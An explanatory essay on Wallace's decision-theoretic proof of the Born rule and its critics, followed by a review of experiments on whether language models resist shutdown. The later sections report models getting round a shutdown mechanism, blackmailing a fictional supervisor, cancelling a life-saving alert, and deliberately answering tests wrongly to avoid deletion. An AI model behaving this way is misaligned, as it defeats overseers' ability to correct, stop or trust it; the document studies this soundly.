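Many defenders of the many-worlds interpretation think a rational agent must use the weighted sum. Under the Born rule, a result's probability equals its branch weight. But if every result happens, it is hard to see what the weights could be probabilities of. In 1999, the physicist David Deutsch proposed an answer based on rational choice. As *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) explains, he treated a measurement as a game and argued that a player who follows certain rules of decision theory must value the game at the average payoff the Born rule predicts.

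The philosopher David Wallace turned this argument into a theorem. *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (Wallace, 2009) proves that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms must maximise expected utility, with branch weights in place of probabilities. Wallace also argues that rationality requires these axioms, so any other way of weighing branches is irrational. Most of the dispute is about this second claim.

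### Wallace's axioms

Wallace's agent knows that many-worlds is true and knows the quantum state of its own branch. A "reward" is anything it cares about, so the coffee robot has two possible rewards, coffee and no coffee. Four of the axioms concern what the agent can do. It can give all its future selves any reward, split its branch into new ones with any weights, and erase the record of how a reward came about. If it can perform an act, it can also perform any act that differs from it slightly enough. The other six concern its preferences:

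| Axiom | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Ordering | The agent can rank all its available acts, and its ranking never goes in a circle |
| Diachronic consistency | If its future selves in every branch would rank one plan at least as high as another, so does the agent now; if some of them would strictly prefer it, so does the agent |
| Microstate indifference | It doesn't care about physical details too fine to make a difference to it |
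| Branching indifference | It doesn't mind splitting into more branches if this leaves everyone's reward the same |
| State supervenience | Its preferences depend only on the physical state in which each act leaves its branch |
| Solution continuity | If it prefers one act to another, a small enough change to either leaves the preference in place |

### A measurement with two results

Suppose the robot measures a particle, and the results "up" and "down" have equal weight. Under plan A, it gets coffee after "up", and under plan B, after "down". The proof that it must find the plans equally good has four steps:

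1. Add a stage to each plan in which the robot erases the record of the result and keeps only the coffee, or the lack of it.
2. By branching indifference, the robot's future selves don't mind this stage. By diachronic consistency, the robot doesn't mind it now, so each plan is as good as the same plan with erasure.
3. With the records gone, both plans lead to the same physical state: coffee in half the weight and no coffee in the other half. By state supervenience, they are equally good.
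4. By ordering, plan A is therefore as good as plan B.

Now suppose "up" has a weight of 2/3 and "down" has 1/3, and the robot gets coffee after "up". After "up", the robot could make a second measurement that splits its branch into two branches of weight 1/3 each. Branching indifference and diachronic consistency imply that this measurement doesn't change the plan's value, so the plan is equivalent to one with three equally weighted branches, two of which contain coffee.

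Wallace extends this reasoning to show that an agent must be indifferent between any two acts that give each reward the same total weight. He then shows that it must prefer more weight on a better reward. This completes the argument for an agent with an occurrence goal, such as the coffee robot, which must choose whichever act gives coffee the most weight. Agents with more than two rewards also need a utility scale. If the best reward has utility 1 and the worst has 0, a middling reward has utility 0.7 when the agent is indifferent between getting it in every branch and getting the best reward in branches of total weight 0.7 and the worst in the rest.

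### How the rival rules break the axioms

An agent that counts branches gives each one equal importance. Suppose a robot that counts branches plans to make a measurement with two possible results, and it will get coffee after only one of them. It values this plan at 1/2. If the robot with the coffee then makes another two-result measurement, two of the three branches contain coffee and the value rises to 2/3. The robot with the coffee has no reason to make this second measurement, but its earlier self would want it to. Wallace concludes that branch counting cannot satisfy both branching indifference and diachronic consistency.

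He doesn't discuss survivors-only or at-least-one weighting by name, but his axioms can be applied to both. For survivors-only weighting, suppose a measurement produces two branches of equal weight. In the first, the robot keeps running and coffee is either certain to arrive or certain not to. In the second, the robot can either shut down or keep running, in which case coffee arrives in half of that branch's weight.

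| First branch | Value if the second robot keeps running | Value if the second robot shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.75 | 1 |
| No coffee | 0.25 | 0 |

Before the measurement, the robot wants its second self to shut down in the first case and keep running in the second. But the second self faces the same choice in both cases. If it considers only its own branch, it will have the same preference in both, which will conflict with the earlier plan in at least one case and so violate diachronic consistency.

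Wallace discusses a similar rule that the philosopher David Albert devised as a counterexample. Albert's agent multiplies each branch's weight by its own body mass there, jokingly reasoning that there is more of it in branches where it is fatter. It would want minders to fatten up its lucky future selves and put the unlucky ones on a diet, although none of those selves would see any point in this. Survivors-only weighting works the same way, but multiplies the weight by 1 if the agent is running and by 0 if it is not. Strictly, shutdown also falls outside Wallace's theorem, because he assumes that the agent can go on to obtain any reward from any branch, and a robot that is off can't.

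At-least-one weighting violates solution continuity. The robot prefers an act that yields coffee in some branch to one that yields coffee in none. But the slightest change to the second act could put coffee in a branch of tiny weight, and the preference would disappear. Wallace thinks no physical agent could act on such fine distinctions. He also says his proof needs continuity mainly to rule out rewards that are infinitely or infinitesimally better than others, so a defender of at-least-one weighting might hope to do without continuity.

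That would not be enough. Suppose coffee is certain in the first branch, and the robot in the second branch can either make coffee or do nothing. That robot considers only its own branch, so it prefers to make coffee. Its earlier self doesn't care which it does, because there will be coffee in the first branch anyway. This difference in preferences violates the strict part of diachronic consistency.

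The square-root robot violates nothing here, because it differs from the weighted-sum robot only when it is unsure about something that is the same in every branch, and Wallace's agent has no such uncertainty.

The survivors-only and at-least-one robots can avoid these conflicts with their later selves if each later self keeps considering every branch. The robot in the second branch would then remember what was due to happen in the first and carry out the original plan. But its preferences would depend on more than the state of its own branch, which violates state supervenience. Whether these robots are irrational therefore depends on whether rationality forbids such preferences.

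### Why Wallace thinks nobody can count branches

Wallace's main objection to branch counting is that there is no definite number of branches. Branches emerge through decoherence, the process by which parts of the quantum state stop noticeably affecting one another, and are not part of the basic equations. Decoherence does not determine exactly how finely to divide the state, so one reasonable division might give a thousand branches and another a million. The total weight of the branches with a given result is almost the same under both divisions.

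Branching also happens constantly, whether or not anyone makes a measurement. Wallace puts the rate at trillions of splits per second or more, though he considers any figure arbitrary. He thinks chaotic systems are probably the main source. An agent that cared about the number of branches could not even approximate its goal.

Even if there were a definite number of branches, counting them would have strange results. The forum post *Ethics in Many Worlds* describes a case in which every world splits into ten each day. A two-hour spa visit in ten days would then be far better than a five-hour visit today, because ten billion copies would enjoy it. The post reports that a philosopher of physics thought this conclusion probably depended on being able to count branches. If the total weight of the branches stays constant, the later visit gets no such advantage.

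The physicist Adrian Kent replies that an agent could count its future selves instead of branches (*One world versus many*, 2009). After a measurement with three possible results, an observer has three successors, one for each state of memory, however finely anyone divides the rest of the world. If one of them then makes a two-result measurement, there are four. The agent could give equal shares to the original three or to the final four, or use a rule that balances the interests of successors at different times. Kent compares this to caring equally about each of one's children and equally about each of one's grandchildren, which is reasonable even though the two aims can conflict. But stray particles cause tiny differences between brains, so the number of future selves may be as unclear as the number of branches. Kent accepts that this makes the rule hard to follow, but not that it makes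 the aim irrational.

At-least-one weighting doesn't require counting at all. It requires only a distinction between some coffee and none.

### Price's objection

The philosopher Huw Price argues that many-worlds gives agents something new to care about. In outline, the argument of Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, is:

1. Decision theory tells agents how to pursue what they care about. It doesn't tell them what to care about, as long as it is real.
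2. If many-worlds is true, the whole branching structure is real.
3. An agent can therefore have preferences about the whole structure, and these need not be built up from preferences about single branches.
4. Maximising the weighted sum is itself a way of ranking whole structures, so it is one such preference among many.
5. An agent that ranks them differently would be acting irrationally, given what it wants, if it followed the Born rule.

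So rationality alone cannot require the Born rule. A preference that coffee arrive in some branch is a simple example of the preferences in the third step. Price's similar example is someone who buys lottery tickets because a small loss for most of their future selves guarantees that one of them will win the jackpot.

Price also gives reasons why ordinary people might not want to maximise a weighted sum. In one story, a shark bites off his leg, and a clinic offers to grow him a new one. He then learns that the clinic will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. He is no happier to hear that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight. If there were only one world, he could ignore an unlikely version of himself because that person would almost certainly never exist. In many-worlds, that person certainly exists, so Price asks why a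 low weight should make the suffering matter less.

The first step is hard to deny, and many-worlds asserts the second. Wallace's axioms exclude the third. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, who defends a version of Deutsch's approach, acknowledges in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* (Greaves 2004) that the approach assigns consequences to individual branches rather than simply to states of the whole multiverse. If the consequences are whole multiverses, nothing in ordinary decision theory counts against the coffee robots. An at-least-one robot gives each possible multiverse a utility of 1 or 0, and when it doesn't know which multiverse is real, it can maximise expected utility in the usual way.

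### The Everettian replies

Greaves regards branch weight as a "caring measure", the degree to which an agent should care about what happens in a branch. According to Price, she argues that a choice in many-worlds is more like an ordinary gamble than like sharing goods fairly among different people, because everyone affected is a future version of the agent. Price answers that decision theory concerns what the agent cares about when it chooses, whether or not that includes its future selves. This answer is particularly strong for an occurrence goal such as coffee arriving, because whether the coffee arrives does not depend on who is there to see it.

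Wallace replies to Price that an agent worried about its unluckiest future selves can give bad results a much lower utility and still follow the Born rule. This accommodates many of Price's examples, but not at-least-one weighting, because no utility for coffee within a single branch can make one branch with coffee matter and a second add nothing.

Wallace also considers a rule suggested by the philosopher Adam Elga, under which a student who prefers physics to history would most like to study physics in half the branches and history in the other half. Wallace asks what stops the student in a history branch from switching to physics. If the student would switch, the plan violates diachronic consistency. If not, the student must value history chosen by this process more than physics chosen by overriding it, and that preference is compatible with the Born rule if the two count as different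 rewards.

Kent thinks an agent's conflict with its future selves can be rational. He could want the world to contain future versions of himself as both a king and a beggar, while knowing that the beggar would try to become a king. Wallace accepts that it isn't irrational to make a copy of yourself, send it to do something unpleasant and prevent it from shirking. But he objects that branching happens everywhere and all the time, and that an agent always in conflict with its future selves could never carry out a plan.

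This is a good argument against an agent whose later selves care only about their own branches. It doesn't apply to an agent whose later selves still care about all the branches, because they agree with the original plan. Wallace needs state supervenience to exclude that agent. He defends this axiom by saying that differences in how acts would affect non-actual states are irrelevant. But other branches are actual if many-worlds is true, so this defence gives no reason to ignore them.

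Another reply is that basing choices on branch weights is no harder to justify than basing them on ordinary probabilities. Price quotes Papineau, who argues that nobody has a good explanation of why people should base their choices on objective probabilities even if there is only one world. If that link needs no justification, believers in many-worlds can assume a similar link for branch weights. Wallace thinks they can prove the link rather than assume it. *The Everett Interpretation* (2021) agrees, and says that no one-world theory of chance has matched this result.

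Price thinks this gets ordinary probability wrong. He compares a probability to a mark on a map that shows where to find water. Someone looking for water needs no further reason to use the mark, because that is what it is for. Probabilities are likewise for making decisions under uncertainty, and an agent that knows every branch will exist has no such uncertainty. *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020) also rejects part of the claimed advantage, arguing that the theorem does not justify the Principal Principle, the rule that people's degrees of belief should match the objective chances they know.

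### Kent's criticism

Kent tests these ideas on simpler multiverses. In one, pressing a red button deletes a universe and creates several successors, each with a different number printed on a tape. The beings who run this multiverse also write a "weight" in the sky of each successor. The weights sum to 1, as probabilities do, but have no other significance, so the inhabitants have no reason to bet by them. Having the mathematical properties of probabilities is therefore not enough to make numbers relevant to decisions. A believer in many-worlds can reply that quantum weights, unlike those in the sky, are part of the physics, but still has to explain why that makes them a guide to action.

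Kent then lists rules the inhabitants could follow. A "future self elitist" mainly wants the best possible version of themselves to exist somewhere. Others judge a bet by its worst result, by its median result or by a vote among their future selves. Each of these rules violates some axiom proposed by Wallace or by Greaves and her co-author Wayne Myrvold, but Kent thinks each has a coherent motive. In his view, the axioms express a preference for weighted averages rather than a requirement of rationality.

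For an occurrence goal, Kent's elitist ranks plans exactly as the Born rule does. The elitist ranks bets by their best result and breaks ties by how much weight that result has. If coffee is the best result, all plans that produce any coffee tie, and the plan that gives coffee the most quantum weight wins. Only an agent that skips the tie-break behaves like the at-least-one robot.

Kent also argues that Wallace applies his standards unevenly. Wallace rejects branch counting because branches have no exact boundaries, but then their weights aren't exact either. Two acts could be so close in value that one is better under one reasonable division into branches and the other is better under another. Wallace's ordering axiom still requires the agent to rank them, so the axiom is an idealisation. However, changing the division probably alters the weights only slightly, whereas it could alter the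 number of branches enormously.

Weighted averages can be impractical too. A branch with a weight of 10⁻²⁵ and a utility of −10³⁰ lowers the average by 100,000, so an agent with unbounded utilities has to examine extremely unlikely branches. An occurrence goal avoids this problem under the Born rule, because a branch of that weight can change the total by at most 10⁻²⁵. Under at-least-one weighting, however, that branch alone can determine the agent's entire utility.

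Besides saying how people should bet, Everettians want to explain why experiments support quantum mechanics. Kent argues that they can't do this if the Born rule is only one reasonable option. He imagines a multiverse with no weights, in which each press of the button creates one universe with a 0 on the tape and one with a 1. After many presses, the inhabitants of each universe take the proportion of zeros they have seen as the true weight of a zero. By that measure, universes like theirs are the important ones, so they all think the evidence confirms their theory, which is false because the multiverse has no weights.

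Kent contrasts this with a single-world account of randomness, in which a theory predicts that nobody will find a much shorter description of the data. In *Guildenstern and Rosencrantz in Quantumland*, Duhamel and Raymond-Robichaud (2011) reply that this substitute for probability has its own conceptual problems, and that some of Kent's worries apply equally to single-world theories. They address only the first part of his paper and do not show that his alternative rules for choosing are irrational.

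### Why follow the axioms?

The most recent criticism goes further than Price's. Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue in *Against Many Worlds* that no principle of rationality can establish the Born rule without assuming it. The usual reason to adopt a way of making decisions is that it makes success more likely, but Everettians can't give that reason until they have shown that weights are probabilities. In some branches, people do the opposite of what any sensible adviser recommends and still succeed, and calling those branches improbable would assume what the argument is meant to prove.

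Adlam and Barandes also question Wallace's use of symmetry, which he sees as central to his proof. In a single world, a die has to land on one side, so something must break the symmetry between its sides, but in many-worlds every result happens and nothing has to break it. Adlam and Barandes compare the many-worlds case to a dartboard at which nobody throws. We can use a round board's symmetry to predict where a dart is likely to land only if we know something about how people throw. If no process selects a branch, they see no reason why symmetries between branches should guide anyone's beliefs.

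Wallace has a partial answer, because he doesn't defend his axioms by promising success. He argues that an agent with circular preferences, or in constant conflict with its future selves, couldn't act on a plan at all. This argument supports ordering and diachronic consistency without relying on probability, but it doesn't give an agent a reason to care only about its own branch.

### Irrational or merely unusual

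An agent that wants coffee to exist in at least one branch is therefore irrational by Wallace's axioms, but not by the ordinary standard of consistent preferences over complete ways the universe could be. It can make plans and keep them if its later selves share its concern for all the branches together. It is better described as unusual than as irrational, and so is a survivors-only agent that has a settled way to rank being off in every branch. Neither Price nor Kent shows that such goals are wise, and an agent with consistent preferences can still do great harm.

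In practice, the at-least-one agent may rarely behave differently from the ordinary coffee robot, because even a slight doubt about many-worlds makes it rank its options the same way. Adlam (2015), in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation*, argues that no experimental result can confirm many-worlds over a rival theory that allows the same result. If so, experiments can't remove the agent's doubt, and it will usually choose as the Born rule recommends without being rationally required to.

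## Whether present AI systems behave as the theory predicts

Developers train language models to predict text, follow instructions and complete tasks, but they don't write utility functions into them, so researchers have to infer from a model's behaviour what it is aiming at, if anything. Suppose a model with a task acts like an agent whose only goal is that the task gets finished. While the task is unfinished, D is usually positive, so the theory predicts that the model will resist shutdown if it can. Once the task is certainly finished, D is zero, so the theory predicts that the model will have no objection to stopping.

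### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested whether thirteen language models would resist shutdown, in an experiment that Thorstad describes in detail. Each model requested maths problems from a list, one at a time, and partway through received a warning that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems, which required getting round the shutdown mechanism. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

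The researchers then told the models to allow shutdown, which cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task, its rate was still 67%. The rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, reports a higher figure from the same study, which ran more than 100,000 trials. Some models reportedly resisted shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow it. The position of the instruction may explain the difference. Thorstad's figures are for an instruction in the user's message, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *SurvAIval* that moving the instruction changed how often models resisted.

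An occurrence goal predicts the high rates seen without any instruction. Thorstad finds them unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do anything but interrupt it. The added instructions worked like the coffee robot's penalty for interfering with its button, which prevents interference only if it is large enough. A plain instruction was enough for GPT-5, while Grok 4 needed one with explicit priority. The theory can explain this difference but could not have predicted it, because nobody could have calculated in advance how much weight each model would give to an instruction.

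### Clearer instructions

In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda published a follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which used a similar set of maths problems. They applied a stricter standard, under which a model complied only if it immediately took the step that would shut it down. Each figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from 1,000 runs:

| Version of the experiment | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
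|---|---|
| The shutdown message comes as a surprise | 7% |
| The user warns the model in advance and tells it to comply | 84% |
| The user also says that shutdown comes before everything else, and how to carry it out | 100% |
| The user adds that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| The shutdown message comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. A model with a true failure rate of about 0.3% could still complete even 1,000 runs without a failure. The researchers don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere.

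If the models strongly preferred to stay on, they should have shown some resistance in the last two versions. If they resisted because they were trying to finish the task, or because conflicting instructions confused them, we would expect the full compliance seen in the last version, where the answers have already been submitted and the instructions no longer conflict. Gemini's written reasoning suggests that both the goal of finishing and the confusion played a part. Whenever it failed to comply after a warning, it wrote that it had to complete its main task or avoid losing its progress.

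In the comments, a critic compares the warned version to a maths quiz where someone has told you to let them take your pen if they try. The critic's point is that the instruction is fairly clear, so hiding the pen would be odd. Another critic says the experiment shows instrumental reasoning, in which the model reasons that staying on helps with its task but gives more weight to a clear instruction. One researcher agrees that the results fit what he calls narrow instrumental convergence, where a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the task it has just been given. He sees no evidence here of a tendency to stay on whatever the task.

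A model that resists shutdown only for the sake of its task still fits the theory of occurrence goals, since the coffee robot resists for the same reason. Where the goal came from matters more to developers. If it came from the model's instructions, developers can add an instruction about shutdown, but this may not work if the model acquired the goal in training.

### Blackmail

Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) found behaviour that is harder to explain by an unfinished task. In the version that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to a company's fictional emails, which showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to *The Law of Stop*, leading models blackmailed him in 79% to 96% of runs. In a more extreme variant, most were willing to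 cancel an emergency alert that would have saved his life.

Zhang and colleagues report that the threat of replacement alone was enough to produce harmful actions in these experiments, and that rules against such behaviour reduced the blackmail without preventing it. An unfinished task therefore can't be the whole explanation. Confusion can't be either, since a model couldn't reasonably interpret its instructions as recommending blackmail. The remaining explanations are a preference for staying on and role-play, in which the model continues a story as it expects such a story to go. The scenario does look very much like a plot, with an affair, a deadline and a single damaging secret. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model playing a threatened machine would write the same emails as one that preferred to stay on. Either model could do real harm with access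 to a real email account.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts that a different change will reduce resistance:

| Explanation | What should reduce resistance |
|---|---|
| The model aims to get the task finished | Finishing the task first, or arranging for someone else to do it |
| Its instructions conflict | Saying which instruction comes first |
| It prefers to keep running | Making the consequences for the model less severe |
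| It is playing a part | Making the situation less like a story |

Zhang and colleagues tested several of these changes in November 2026 on fifteen models, including some much newer than those above. In each scenario, a simulated person gives the model a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, hand over its work or report its own mistake. The model acts through simulated tools, and a log of its tool use shows whether it took the step the person needed. The researchers define self-preservation by behaviour, regardless of motive, and count a protest as self-preservation even if the model then complies.

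On this definition, the models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, and in 70% of those runs the necessary step never happened. The self-preservation rate was 64% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4% for its newer Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also had one of the lowest rates, and when it objected, it usually did so openly.

To compare causes, the researchers took twelve scenarios and changed one feature at a time. The figures are percentages of all runs, and the first two columns give the reason the model stated for resisting:

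| Change to the scenario | Cites the task | Cites its own fate | Resists, and the step doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 | 24 |
| The model faces restrictions instead of deletion | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| The work will get done without the model | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| A better successor is ready | 9 | 9 | 19 |
| The scenario exaggerates the consequences into a disaster | 8 | 9 | 18 |

The third row directly tests the theory. In the original scenarios, the work had about a 30% chance of getting done without the model. Raising this probability, P(E | off), lowers D, and resistance in which the model cited the task fell by half. Resistance in which the model cited its own fate did not change, but it fell by more than two-thirds when the model no longer faced deletion. These models therefore seem to resist for at least two reasons, and an occurrence goal explains only one of them.

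The other rows fit the theory less well. An agent that cares only about the task should be willing to stop if a better successor will take over, but the drop in resistance from 24% to 19% was not statistically significant. If the models were acting out a drama, a more dramatic version of the test should have increased resistance, but resistance fell. This counts against the simplest form of the role-play explanation, though the disaster in that version might also have made the test easier to recognise.

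A model's stated reason may not be its real one, so Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that differed in who a decision would harm. When a high score on a knowledge test would lead to the model's replacement and deletion, the models deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of runs, compared with 5% when the score had no consequences. But a coding agent was mostly protecting something other than itself, since it was more reluctant to delete itself when its memory held a free clinic's only copy of some notes (54%) than when it didn't (10%).

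### Requests to stop

Biyani and colleagues found much less resistance to shutdown when they inserted requests to stop into recordings of agents at work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3% of tests on any set of tasks. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on a set of command-line tasks.

Models complied most often when the message said that the team had cancelled the task. In recordings of real software developers at work, they failed to comply 0.3% of the time when told the task was cancelled and 2.7% of the time when simply asked to stop. This fits an occurrence goal, because a model that was trying to produce a result has less reason to carry on once nobody wants it.

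Many refusals reflected doubt about who was asking. On the command-line tasks, 38.6% of the responses that failed to comply described the request as suspicious. When the researchers removed the means of checking a request, Qwen's rate of non-compliance on these tasks rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%. Ignoring an unverified message can be the right decision, since anyone might have planted it. When the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files and data that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 requests and Fable 5 for one. A model that carries on after an unverified request may therefore be guarding against tampering, so its behavior is weak evidence about whether it would resist its owner.

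These tests measure only what an agent does after it receives a shutdown request. An agent that had persuaded its owner never to make one would count as fully compliant, even though it had prevented the shutdown button from being pressed, as Thornley's First Theorem predicts an agent that prefers to stay on will do.

### When a model recognises a test

Models increasingly detect that they are in an experiment. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5's outputs mention this significantly more often than those of earlier models. This makes the results harder to interpret, because recognising a test can change behaviour in either direction.

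A model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Zhang and colleagues report that in the experiments by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. If the model was hiding what it would really do, tests understate the danger. But the researchers did not control what the model concluded, and it may also have been role-playing most fully in the runs in which it called the story real.

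Recognising a test can also increase resistance to shutdown. In 33% of the runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply, its reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The share rose to 89% among failures that followed a warning. One of the Google DeepMind researchers compares the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. Many players would assume that the puzzle was to get the key without ending the game.

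Zhang and colleagues conclude that recognising a test is unlikely to be the main cause of self-preservation in the newer models. Of the three models whose reasoning they could read, two said in at least 95% of runs that they were probably being tested, and still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of runs. Telling models that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate of self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. These results don't show what the models would do if they were convinced that the situation was real.

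Biyani and colleagues tried to make their tests harder to recognize as tests. They had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Tests built from recordings of real developers averaged 0.43 before the shutdown request and 0.79 after it. Transcripts of genuine use scored 0.81, so tests built this way can look about as natural as ordinary work. Tests built from standard benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher.

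### What training leaves open

Even perfectly disguised tests cover only some of the situations a system will meet. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask what an agent trained with rewards is likely to do in a new situation. They consider every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible, and assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them. The agent then enters a situation where it can shut down or stay on, but can't return to any state it visited in training. Rewards are never negative, and the agent receives the reward for shutting down only once.

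Suppose a robot trained in one office moves to another building, where it can either shut down or wait in the lobby for ever. Each step counts three-quarters as much as the one before, so a reward of 1 per step in the lobby is worth 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 4. The key step of the proof swaps the rewards for the two states:

| Reward function | Reward for shutdown | Reward per step in the lobby | Value of shutting down | Value of waiting | What the robot does |
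|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | Shuts down |
| Swapped | 1 | 5 | 1 | 20 | Stays on |

The robot visited neither state in training, so both functions fit its training equally well. The swap works whenever V, the discounted number of visits the agent can make to the other state, is above 1. Here V is 4. If shutdown is the best choice before the swap, it must have the higher reward. After the swap, the agent can collect that higher reward V times by staying on, so it no longer shuts down.

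If there are n states like the lobby, each reward function that favours shutdown has n swapped versions that don't, and no two of these functions share a swapped version. So at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions favour staying on, or 90% if there are nine such states.

The result depends heavily on how the rewards work. Suppose rewards could be negative, and the robot got −2 for shutting down and −1 for each step in the lobby. Shutting down is then worth −2 and waiting is worth −4. After the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth −1 and waiting is worth −8, so the robot shuts down either way. The proof also requires a reward that the agent can collect repeatedly. An occurrence goal gives its reward only once, so V can't exceed 1 and the swap gives the agent no reason to stay on.

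Thorstad uses the example of the albino snake to reject the assumption of equal likelihood. He argues by the same reasoning that a system that has learned to respect reasonable requests will probably respect an unfamiliar request to shut down, particularly an urgent one with good reasons. He accepts that developers might make systems safer by including more shutdown requests in training, but says the theorem doesn't show this.

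An example in Krakovna and Kramar's paper gives some support to both sides. Developers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. The developers wanted it to get the coin, but it had learned to reach the end. That goal was still not arbitrary, so training clearly constrained what the agent did in the new levels.

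Training can also spread an unwanted tendency. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on single replies that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving, because shutdown would lose things like unfinished work. They then tested the models in conversations of up to eight turns, across 36 scenarios about shutdown and replacement. In one conversation, a model argued clearly for being kept running but did not refuse or deceive anyone. If training carries over to new situations in this way, Thorstad is right to reject equal likelihood, and what developers train into a model matters even more.

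The low rates found by Biyani and colleagues also suggest that current models don't act on random rewards when someone asks them to stop. But this is weak evidence about new situations, because the models have probably seen many requests to stop during training.

### Whether a language model has a utility function

A utility function might be the wrong way to describe a language model altogether. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that it is a good description, and a better one for larger models. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. Because the choices varied, they gave each outcome x a normal distribution of utilities with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

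P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. The largest models' preferences among three outcomes were circular less than 1% of the time, and their utilities for lotteries were closer to the expected values. When they could answer freely, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models were also less favourable to outcomes in which their own preferences would later reverse, though the researchers don't take this as evidence that present models resist such changes.

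Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*, based on the principle that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The average pass rate was 59.5%, and the best model, Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, reached 80.1%.

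Even one small dip counts as a failure, and the models' choices mostly moved in the right direction. Preferential gaps are unlikely to explain the dips, because the models usually made the same choice nearly every time, while an agent with no preference could choose either option. Larger models weren't reliably better, since the middle-sized of three GPT-5.4 models did better than the largest. All three did better with reasoning switched on.

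Even a consistent ranking of outcomes may have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices and predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked one in 51.2% of cases, which is no better than chance. They preferred work done after a direct appeal to try hard in 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could do better work when asked.

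Consequences can still affect a model's behaviour. In the knowledge test by Zhang and colleagues, the prospect of deletion made models fail on purpose nearly five times as often. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they used different models and very different consequences. But they show that a model's stated preferences are a poor guide to what will influence its work.

The theory of occurrence goals can predict what a model will do about shutdown during one task even if the model has no utility function over everything. The model only has to tend to choose whatever makes finishing that task more likely. Some models resist shutdown less when other people can cover the work or when the team has cancelled it, which suggests that they do choose this way. The theory could predict how a model would treat shutdown across all its tasks only if the model ranked outcomes consistently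 from one situation to the next, and the tests by Ajayi and colleagues suggest that current models don't.
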